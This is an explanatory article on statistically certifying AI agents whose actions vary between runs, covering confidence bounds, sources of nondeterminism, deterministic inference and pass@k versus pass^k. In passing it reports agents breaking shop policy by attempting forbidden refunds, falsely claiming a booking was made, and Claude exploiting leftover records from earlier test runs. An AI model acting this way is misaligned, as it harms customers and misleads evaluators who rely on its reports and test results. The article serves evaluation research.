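# Certifying an AI agent whose actions differ from run to run

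## What it means to certify an agent that varies from run to run

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. The model reads a request, picks an action such as looking up an order, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Certifying an agent means stating that it has a particular property under particular conditions, based on evidence that outsiders can examine.

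Engineering certification developed around machines that behave the same way every time. Aviation regulators, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same response. An AI agent given the same request twice may take different steps and reach a different result. Certifying an agent therefore means making a claim about probabilities, and much of the difficulty is in deciding exactly which probability to use.

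### An agent that handles refunds

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop where an agent handles customer requests such as refunds. The simulation has a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, fifteen tools for reading and changing it, a written policy, and a second language model that plays the customer. *LedgerAgent* (2026) follows one task from the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. A customer named Chen Silva has received two tablets and wants to return the more expensive one and have the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already on file, and Silva paid by gift card. The agent found the customer by name and postcode, read the account and four orders, and offered to refund the Mastercard. The customer agreed, and the agent issued the refund call, but a rule check in the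 surrounding program blocked it. The customer complained, then accepted a refund to the gift card, and the database ended in the correct state.

That was one *run*, a single attempt at one task from a fresh starting state (papers also write "trial" or "sample"). Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations, from the first lookup to the final return. The *grader* is the check that decides whether a run succeeded or broke a rule. In τ-bench, the grader compares the final database with the only correct one and looks for the required information in the agent's messages, so runs with different conversations can pass. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The *configuration* is everything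 that stays fixed during a test: model version, settings, prompt, tools, surrounding program and environment.

A run can also produce the right database even if the agent breaks the policy. The retail policy, which *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reproduces in part, requires the agent to establish the customer's identity first. Before making any change, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit yes. An agent that refunds Silva's gift card without asking leaves the same database as one that asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader doesn't detect such violations.

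Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench and had a language model judge each transcript against the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.16 when runs with violations no longer counted as successes, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model it had beaten on the ordinary score. The violations include misstatements to the customer as well as forbidden actions. The judge makes mistakes, but the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

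A sensible grader for refunds checks the final state and a short list of steps that the agent must take or must never take. Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. That works for the order in which an agent looks things up, but not for the identity check. Anthropic's own sample grader for a refund agent requires an identity check and caps the refund at $100.

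### From one test to a claim about many runs

An ordinary software test asserts one output for one input: `assert f(x) == y`. One run is enough, because another would give the same result. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces the equality with P[f(x) satisfies φ] ≥ θ, where φ is some property of the output and θ is a threshold. A single run can then pass or fail by chance. Programmers call ordinary tests flaky when they pass and fail without any change to the code, and treat the flakiness as a defect to remove. But an agent itself varies from run to run, partly because its model chooses words at random, so the variation is part of what is being tested.

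The general form of a certificate is then:

> For this configuration and this input distribution, the probability that a run has property X is at least θ, at confidence 1 − α.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for writing such specifications, describes the usual way to obtain a certificate. The tester draws inputs independently from the distribution, runs the system on each, and counts the desirable results. The tester then uses the count to compute an interval for the unknown probability of a desirable result.

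**Configuration.** The rule check that stopped the Mastercard refund is part of the agent that passed. Without it, the same model would have attempted the same call and probably left the database in the wrong state. Changing any component produces a different agent with its own success probability, which is one reason certificates lapse.

The **input distribution** is the stated mix of tasks and phrasings to which the certificate applies. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), an agent succeeds on one task with probability 0.2 and on another with probability 0.8. If three quarters of requests are for the harder task, its overall success probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If three quarters are for the easier task, it is 0.65, so a success rate means little without a stated mix of requests.

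The grader must be able to decide **property X** from the trajectory and the final state. It can decide "the final database is correct, and the agent did not change it before the customer agreed", but not "handles refunds well". Any fault in the grader carries over to the certificate, and such faults are common. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including some in the answer key.

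Statistics cannot determine what the **threshold θ** should be. At θ = 0.99, a shop with 10,000 requests a day could have 100 bad runs among them and still have a valid certificate.

The **confidence**, 1 − α, describes the testing procedure. At 95% confidence, if the tester repeated the whole test many times with fresh runs, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct. Confidence is easy to confuse with θ, but an agent with a success probability of at least 0.7 at 99% confidence is very different from one with a success probability of at least 0.99 at 70% confidence.

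### Does the path vary, does the outcome vary, and how bad can it get?

People who call an agent "inconsistent" may mean that it takes different steps each time, that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, or that it might one day do something terrible. Rabanser and colleagues measure these separately, as trajectory consistency, outcome consistency and safety. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

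Different paths are often harmless. One run reads the customer's account before the orders, another reads it afterwards, and both refund the gift card. Similar paths can also lead to different outcomes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools that an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them. In Silva's case, $989.70 depends on that distinction, because the forbidden refund and the correct one use the same tool on the same order and differ only in the payment method argument. A comparison of tool names alone would rate the two calls identical.

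An agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Both of these agents score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) shows how often these combinations occur. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using three tools to search and read a fixed set of documents. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model. The table gives the number of questions, out of 200, on which the paths were similar (at most two distinct sequences) or varied (four or more), split by whether the model's most common answer was right. It omits questions with exactly three sequences.

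| Model | Similar paths, right | Similar paths, wrong | Varied paths, right | Varied paths, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 123 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 11 | 76 | 28 |

Llama's runs differed on most questions, but its answers were usually right. Claude, the most consistent of the four, made most of its errors on questions where its runs were similar. On the hard questions, about 30% of the "similar but wrong" cases were correct answers marked wrong because they were spelled differently, but most of the cases in that column are real errors. Customer-service tasks show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on τ²-bench, and on one of its measures of agreement, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs scored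 0.40. Failed runs are less alike than successful ones, but they are far from random. Agreement between runs is therefore some evidence of correctness, but a poor substitute for a grader.

Success rate and outcome consistency don't measure how bad the worst outcome can be. Suppose two refund agents both succeed in 90% of runs and have the same outcome consistency. When the first fails, it refuses a valid request and the customer writes in again. When the second fails, it sometimes sends the money to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. (On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models they tested.) A shop that cares about the worst case needs either a second certificate with its own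 property, such as "no refund exceeds the price paid", and a much higher θ, or a rule in the program that makes the bad action impossible.

### What 18 successes in 20 runs can support

Suppose the refund agent attempts Silva's task 20 times and succeeds 18 times. Its *per-task success probability* p is the chance that this configuration succeeds on this task in a single run. Milletarì and Kundu describe p as a fixed but unknown number, even though the outcome varies randomly across attempts. The observed rate of 0.90 is an estimate of p.

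If every run succeeds with the same probability p, and no run influences another, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 gets exactly 18 successes in 20 runs in about 29% of tests. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 gets 18 or more in about 21% of tests, and one with a true rate of 0.7 does so in 3.5%. A result of 18 out of 20 is therefore quite consistent with a true rate of 0.8.

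A confidence interval collects the values of p that the result does not rule out. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Chaudhary and colleagues report as the usual choice in earlier certification work on language models, reads them off the binomial formula. Its lower end is the p at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the p at which 18 or fewer would. For 18 of 20 the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. Bhardwaj mostly uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples:

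[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 0.70 to 0.97. For formal guarantees Bhardwaj goes back to Clopper–Pearson.

A certificate needs only a lower bound, so the tester can allocate the whole 5% of permitted error to that end, which raises the Clopper–Pearson bound from 0.68 to 0.71. The certified claim is then that, for this configuration and this task, the agent leaves the correct database with probability at least 0.71, at 95% confidence. This is a much weaker claim than "90% success". By the same calculation, a single passing run supports a lower bound of only 0.05. More runs narrow the interval slowly. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the Wilson interval is about 0.85 to 0.93, so ten times as many runs makes the interval roughly a third as wide.

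All these numbers assume that runs are independent. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explicitly assumes that calls to a model in fresh context windows behave as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Testers can violate this assumption without noticing. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can return a delivered order only once, so if testers don't reset the database between runs, the first success makes every later one impossible. In some internal tests at Anthropic, by contrast, earlier runs left behind a record of code changes, and Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading it. Runs that share a machine short of memory may also all fail together, for a reason that has little to do with the agent.

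*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that standard bounds for independent samples do not apply because each step of an agent's trajectory depends on the steps before it and identical instructions may yield different plans. This is right about steps, and a tester who counted an agent's 200 tool calls as 200 independent trials would get a badly overconfident answer. The objection is much weaker when the unit is the whole run, because separate runs from a clean start remain independent however the steps within each run depend on each other. A fixed distribution also produces different plans on different occasions. The main danger is that the distribution changes during the test, for example because the provider updates the model halfway through.

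Twenty independent runs of Silva's task are evidence only about that task. To certify the agent on refund requests in general, the tester must also draw the requests at random from the input distribution. If each run uses a newly drawn request, the same binomial formula applies, with p now the average success probability over that distribution. Milletarì and Kundu show that if the tester instead repeats a fixed set of tasks, more runs can make the estimate for that set arbitrarily precise while leaving performance on other requests uncertain.

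## Why identical inputs lead to different actions

Much of the variation between two runs of an agent is there by design. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of token i is

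pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the less likely tokens come up.

Suppose the refund agent is filling in the payment method for Silva's refund, and the only plausible continuations are "gift card", with a logit of 5, and "Mastercard", with a logit of 2. At T = 1 the agent writes "Mastercard" in about 4.7% of runs. At T = 0.5 the share falls to about 0.25%. At T = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the agent always writes "gift card".

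*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* isolated the variation caused by the model by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The researchers left the temperature at 1, the default at most providers, to measure agents as companies deploy them.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not the variation in the logits, and testers can't do it with every model. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. GPT-5 models accept only the default value of 1, as an error message in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows.

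### Rounding on a busy server

Computers round after almost every arithmetic operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025): (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model performs a vast number of such additions to compute its logits.

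A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add in a different order for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When three more rows arrive, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. A common explanation was that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this is mostly not the cause, because kernels usually give exactly the same result when they run twice on the same data.

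Silva's refund can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. When the lab sent one prompt to a standard server 1,000 times, it got 80 different completions. Servers with other kinds of chips have the same problem, according to the post (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These rounding differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case at the 280th token of a response, where a logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625 and two candidates swapped places. (In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.125 is the smallest step between numbers of that size.) The server was handling only one request, so batch size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers traced this case to one library's routine for attention, the part of the model that relates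 tokens to each other, and the variation stopped when they switched that routine off. Outputs can also change with the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes.

The other requests in a batch sometimes change an agent's actions. Qi and colleagues ran 188 queries that ask a model to call a tool, and changed only the other requests in the batch. The model produced a different call for two of the queries.

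### What the agent reads along the way

A tool can respond differently to the same call. The order database may time out in one run, or return a new timestamp. Details that look irrelevant can also affect what an agent does. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider a coding agent would choose if nobody specified one. The testers ran it under the username "azureuser", so the name of Microsoft's own cloud service appeared in every file path, and the agent picked Azure. They couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway. In another Microsoft test, several models asked to write the same application used .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux.

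Some of these details change on every run. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations among language models differed between runs even at temperature 0, and attributed this partly to the new names and identifiers given to the agents each time. Similarly, if a test puts a new session number into the refund agent's prompt on each run, its inputs are not quite identical.

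When runs have a limit on time or on the number of steps, a difference in speed can change the outcome. If the database is slow, one run may hit the limit just before the refund and another just after. But a run that omits an action has not necessarily hit a limit. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeatedly ran agents that enter clinical orders. One of them, built on a Llama model, placed no order in 72 runs, although it did place one in other runs of the same task. Only 4 of the 72 had reached the limit on rounds. In 61 of them, the agent declared itself finished.

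In τ-bench the customer is also a language model, and its messages vary between runs. In one run the simulated Silva accepts the gift card at once, while in another Silva argues for three messages until the agent gives in. A tester could replace the customer with a fixed script, but the script fails when the agent asks something it doesn't cover. Real customers vary too, so a certificate for the refund agent should include this variation. It is part of the input distribution, so a tester shouldn't report it as inconsistency in the agent.

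Finally, the model or the program around it may change without notice. Microsoft warns that coding agents update themselves, sometimes with new instructions to the model that no changelog mentions. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored a reasoning effort setting for newer Claude models. It then began passing the setting on, so a program that already sent it could start to behave differently with no change to its own code. Using a dated model version helps until the provider retires it. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. More runs don't average out a change in the model or program, so the agent needs a new test.

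### How a small difference grows

A model computes each token from all the text before it, so once two runs differ by a single token, their inputs differ at every later step. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this by running the same requests one at a time and then on a busy server. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched exactly. After the first mismatch, most pairs of responses matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

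A simple example shows why long runs almost always split. Suppose two runs that have agreed so far have a 0.1% chance of differing at the next token. The chance that they still agree after n tokens is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.7% after 5,000. Half of all pairs split within the first 693 tokens. If the chance per token were ten times smaller, 61% of pairs would still agree after 5,000 tokens. For 99% to agree at that length, the chance per token would have to be about two in a million. In real runs the chance varies from token to token, because the model's choice is nearly certain for most tokens but close between two or more options for a few.

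*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, applies the same arithmetic to decisions. If each decision recurs with probability at most κ, two runs agree on all L decisions with probability at most κᴸ. Lowering the temperature raises κ a little, but having the program make a decision instead of the model reduces L, which usually helps far more. For example, if a refund agent's program always fetches the customer's orders before the model starts, there are fewer points where its runs can differ.

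The tools then amplify the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) follows two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0, which delays the first difference but doesn't prevent it. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and the second searched a whole directory, so they worked from different results. The first inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the code, while the second found the right place and passed.

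Most differences in wording don't change what the agent does. "I'll look up your order" and "Let me find that order" lead to the same lookup, and the database returns the same record. A difference is dangerous when it changes what the agent learns or commits to. For example, the refund agent might write "I can refund your Mastercard" in one run and "I can refund your gift card" in another. If the customer says yes, that reply becomes part of the agent's input, and in the first run the agent now has the customer's explicit agreement to a forbidden refund.

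### Making a run repeatable

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, any two requests with the same prompt and initial random state produce bit-identical logits at every position that both reach. The same random numbers then select the same tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab made output repeatable with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 runs of its prompt then gave the same completion. These kernels are slower because they can no longer adapt to the load. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, adopted the method the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

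Later systems avoid special kernels for most of the work. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, and returns to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Only requests that must be deterministic need this check. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt alone, then pad every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary batch but fix the shape of the computation for the request that must be deterministic, so that other requests in the batch can't affect it.

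| Source | Method | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, another serving program | 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26 |
| LMSYS | Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | 34% slower than normal on average |
| Gond and colleagues | Recompute and compare | Within 3% of normal throughput when one request in 11 needs determinism |
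| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed batch size | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant vLLM |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixed shape for the protected request | 0.5% to 0.8% slower than ordinary batching in PyTorch |

The figures come from different models, machines and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The throughput lost to batch-invariant kernels also varies a lot with the workload. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% for SGLang, and Zhao and colleagues measured up to 74% for vLLM. Still, the newer methods lose much less throughput, and that loss alone is becoming a weak reason to refuse determinism to an auditor who needs it.

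A server's "deterministic" mode doesn't always give identical results. Servers also split long prompts into chunks and reuse earlier computation, and both can change the order of additions. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang for these effects. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed in every category of test, and vLLM's results matched in none of the 90 comparisons that varied only the chunking. The researchers' own system, which is backed by machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. These effects are particularly relevant to agents, which have long prompts and reuse much of their earlier text.

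Sampling can be deterministic even at temperatures above 0. In SGLang, a request can include a *seed*, a number from which the software derives all its random draws, and the same input with the same seed gives the same sample. Zhao and colleagues attach the random numbers to the request instead of to its place in the batch, so the draws don't change when another user's request finishes.

A tester can also record every tool response and every message from the simulated customer, then return them in the same sequence on replay. The recording covers only the path the agent took. If a developer edits the prompt and the agent then opens an order it hadn't opened before, the recording has no response to return, and the tester needs a working simulation of the shop. Microsoft also recommends fixing the operating system and tool versions in a container, and storing a list of those versions with each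 result.

### Repeatability and reliability

The case for determinism is strong when someone needs to reproduce a run. If the refund agent sends money to a stranger once in 200 runs, an engineer who can reproduce that run can find the step where it went wrong, change something, and check whether the step comes out differently. Gond and colleagues list evaluation, safety audits and regression tests (which check that an update hasn't broken anything) as work that needs exact reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, use deterministic execution for debugging. It is also better if Silva's refund doesn't depend on other people's traffic.

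Determinism would settle the question of reliability if a tester could try every possible input. Suppose the shop accepted refund requests only through a form with 500 possible combinations of entries, and the agent saw nothing else. A tester could run each combination once and know the result of every future request, as long as the configuration stayed the same. But customers write in their own words and have different orders, so nearly every real request is new.

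For such requests, determinism fixes one outcome for each exact input. Suppose the agent normally succeeds on requests like Silva's with probability 0.9. With a fixed seed, Silva's exact message either always succeeds or always fails. "Please return the pricier tablet" and "I want to send back the more expensive one" are different inputs, each with its own fixed result. If 1,000 customers make similar requests in their own words, about 100 of those requests still fail. Results now vary between requests that mean the same thing instead of between runs of one request. Earlier studies summarised by Bjarnason and colleagues found that even changes in spacing, punctuation or capital letters can shift performance substantially.

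Always taking the most likely token (temperature 0) can also make an agent perform worse. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, running in the same program. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0 and at its usual setting of 0.2. Fixing the random seed avoids this problem because it allows repeatable runs at any temperature.

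Fixing the seed can make an agent look more reliable than it is, though. Twenty runs of Silva's task with the same seed and the same recorded responses are copies of one run. If that run passes, a tester who treats the copies as independent will calculate a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.86 on the success probability, instead of the 0.05 that one pass supports. Trying different seeds until the whole test passes is worse. An agent that succeeds on each of 20 tasks with probability 0.9 will pass all 20 with about one seed in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and there is no reason to expect that seed to do better on new requests.

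A repeatable agent can still be wrong, and repeating the same errors causes its own problems. If a customer resends a failed message word for word and the seed and account data haven't changed, the agent fails again. A fraudster who finds a wording that makes the agent move money to the wrong card can reuse it under the same conditions.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes too far in opposing deterministic inference altogether. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) focuses more usefully on which parts of a system need to be deterministic for a given governance requirement. An auditor who wants to know what the agent did needs only the recorded transcript. An engineer who wants to know what it would have done under a different rule needs deterministic inference, the seed, and a simulation of the shop. A tester who wants to estimate the success probability needs runs that differ. The shop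 can serve all three by drawing a new seed for every run and recording it along with the tool responses.

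## Measuring success over repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Once a tester has run an agent several times on each task, two scores can summarise the results. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs on the same task succeeds. *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k of them succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in the test. For a single task on which the agent succeeds with probability p in each independent run,

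pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If the refund agent succeeds on Silva's task with probability 0.9, its pass@3 is 0.999 and its pass^3 is 0.73. At k = 1 both scores equal the success rate. For larger k they can differ widely, so a reader who sees "95%" in a report needs to know which score it is and what k was.

### From code generation to customer service

Researchers first used pass@k for models that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and made it standard. They wrote 164 programming problems, each with about eight unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 70.2% at least once. On one problem, a single attempt succeeded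 with probability 0.005, so the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts was 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score of a system that makes k attempts and has an oracle, here the unit tests, choose the best. They also tried choosing without the oracle on Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the attempt was chosen using the unit tests, and 44.5% when the researchers took the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. Most of the benefit of the extra 99 attempts therefore depended on the tests.

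pass^k came with τ-bench in 2024. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits the discovery of solutions, while customer service needs reliability, and so they asked how often an agent succeeds every time. The best of the twelve models they tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of its runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The agent's temperature was 0 in these tests, and much of the variation came from the simulated customer.

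### Estimating both scores from one set of runs

Suppose the refund agent attempts Silva's task m = 10 times and succeeds c = 8 times, and the tester wants to know pass^5. Splitting the ten runs into two groups of five would give only two observations. It is better to consider every possible group of five. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten runs contain C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of those consist entirely of successes. The estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. In general,

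pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).

The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups of k runs that consist entirely of failures. Silva's task had only two failures, so no group of five runs can be all failures, and the estimate of pass@5 is 1.

These estimators are unbiased, which means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any five different runs are independent attempts, so the probability that all five succeed is p⁵. The estimate is the fraction of the 252 possible groups of five that are all successes, so its expected value is also p⁵. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value. The same argument with failures in place of successes gives the result for pass@k.

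If five of the ten runs are picked one at a time, the chance that all five are successes is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.22. The fractions shrink because each success picked leaves fewer to pick from. Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler but gives a higher figure, 0.8⁵ = 0.33. It uses 8/10 every time, as if each run went back into the pool before the next pick. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, it can therefore count the same run as more than one attempt.

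For example, if an agent with a success probability of 0.5 is run twice, the true pass^2 is 0.25. A quarter of such tests end with two successes, half with one and a quarter with none. The shortcut gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, which averages 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages 0.25. The shortcut is too high on average because the curve pᵏ bends upward, so overestimating the success rate raises the result by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

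Eight successes in ten runs don't show that the refund agent's p is exactly 0.8. If it were, the true pass^5 would be 0.33, the same as the shortcut's estimate. But if such an agent were given many ten-run tests, some would end with nine or ten successes, and the shortcut's estimates would average 0.41. The unbiased formula gives a lower estimate than the shortcut when there are eight successes, which offsets the high estimates from tests with nine or ten.

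The shortcut for pass@k is 1 − (1 − c/m)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues found that it underestimates pass@k even when m is more than five times k, and that a model can seem better simply because the tester took more samples. The shortcut for pass^k overestimates pass^k, and that error matters more for a certificate because it makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. For one task with p = 0.8 and ten runs, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives the pass^5 estimate a standard deviation of 0.29, when the true value is 0.33. With only five runs, the standard deviation is 0.47 because the estimate can only be 0 or 1. The estimates become useful when the tester averages them over many tasks. Extreme values need particular care. An agent with p = 0.8 succeeds in all ten runs in about 11% of tests, and its estimated pass^5 is then exactly 1.

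The formulas also assume that m counts runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the mistake of using m to count the unit tests of a single submission. A program that passes 4 of its 10 unit tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets exactly 1, even though both programs are wrong and the agent ran only once for each.

### Why the average success rate determines neither score

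The table shows three test suites, which are sets of tasks. In each, the refund agent succeeds in 80% of runs on average.

| How the tasks differ | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has success probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 | almost 1 |
| Half the tasks have probability 1, half have 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 | almost 1 |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% never do | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

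If every task has a 0.8 probability of success, any task can fail on any run, and a long enough series of runs will almost certainly include a failure. Repetition adds no information when each task either always or never succeeds, because the first run shows how the rest will end. Anthropic's guide to agent tests states that by k = 10 the two scores "tell opposite stories", with pass@k near 100% and pass^k near 0%. This holds for a task on which the agent succeeds about half the time, but in the bottom row of the table the two scores are equal at every k.

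As k grows, pᵏ shrinks towards 0 for every task with p below 1 and stays at 1 for tasks that never fail. A suite's pass^k therefore levels off at the share of tasks that never fail, which is 0 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that pass@k levels off at the share of tasks with p above 0.

Raising the suite's average to the power k would give 0.17 in all three rows, which is right only when all tasks are equally hard. When difficulty varies, this result is too low, again because pᵏ bends upward, and the corresponding formula for pass@k, one minus the average failure rate to the power k, is too high. The correct procedure, which Milletarì and Kundu recommend, is to compute the score for each task and then average over tasks. The error from using the suite average can be large. GPT-4o's average on τ-bench, raised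 to the eighth power, is 0.612⁸, or 2%, whereas its measured pass^8 was close to 25%. GPT-4o was unreliable, but its failures were much more concentrated on particular tasks than they would be if all tasks were equally hard.

Bay and Yearick measured this concentration in older tests of two Llama-3 models on maths problems. They divided the variance of p across problems by the largest variance possible with the same average p. The result is 0 if all problems are equally hard and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. The three rows of the table score 0, 0.25 and 1. The four combinations of model and benchmark scored between 0.41 and 0.61, so it is clearly wrong to assume that all tasks in suites like these are equally hard.

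Repeated runs of one task can show the same effect if they share a hidden condition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the state of a cache as an example. If the refund agent always succeeds when the order database is fast and always fails when it is slow, and the database is slow on one day in five, then eight runs on a randomly chosen day all succeed with probability 0.8, not 0.17. A tester who ran everything on a fast day would conclude that the agent never fails. Repeating the test on different days is the obvious remedy. The model itself seems to be a minor source of this problem. In Bay and Yearick's data, a small Llama model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between five separate sessions.

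The average success rate raised to the power k is the probability that an agent succeeds on k requests drawn independently from the input distribution. If eight customers each bring such a request and the average is 0.8, all eight requests succeed with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.17, whichever row of the table describes the agent. pass^8 measures how often eight attempts at the *same* request all succeed. The agent in the third row has a pass^8 of 0.8 but will still usually fail at least one of the next eight customers, so pass^8 greatly overstates its chance of serving them all successfully.

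### Choosing the score that fits the decision

pass@k is a sensible score when something can recognise a success and failed attempts do no harm. Code with a good test suite often meets both conditions, and so does a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The agent tries until an attempt passes, and the only cost of failure is time and computing.

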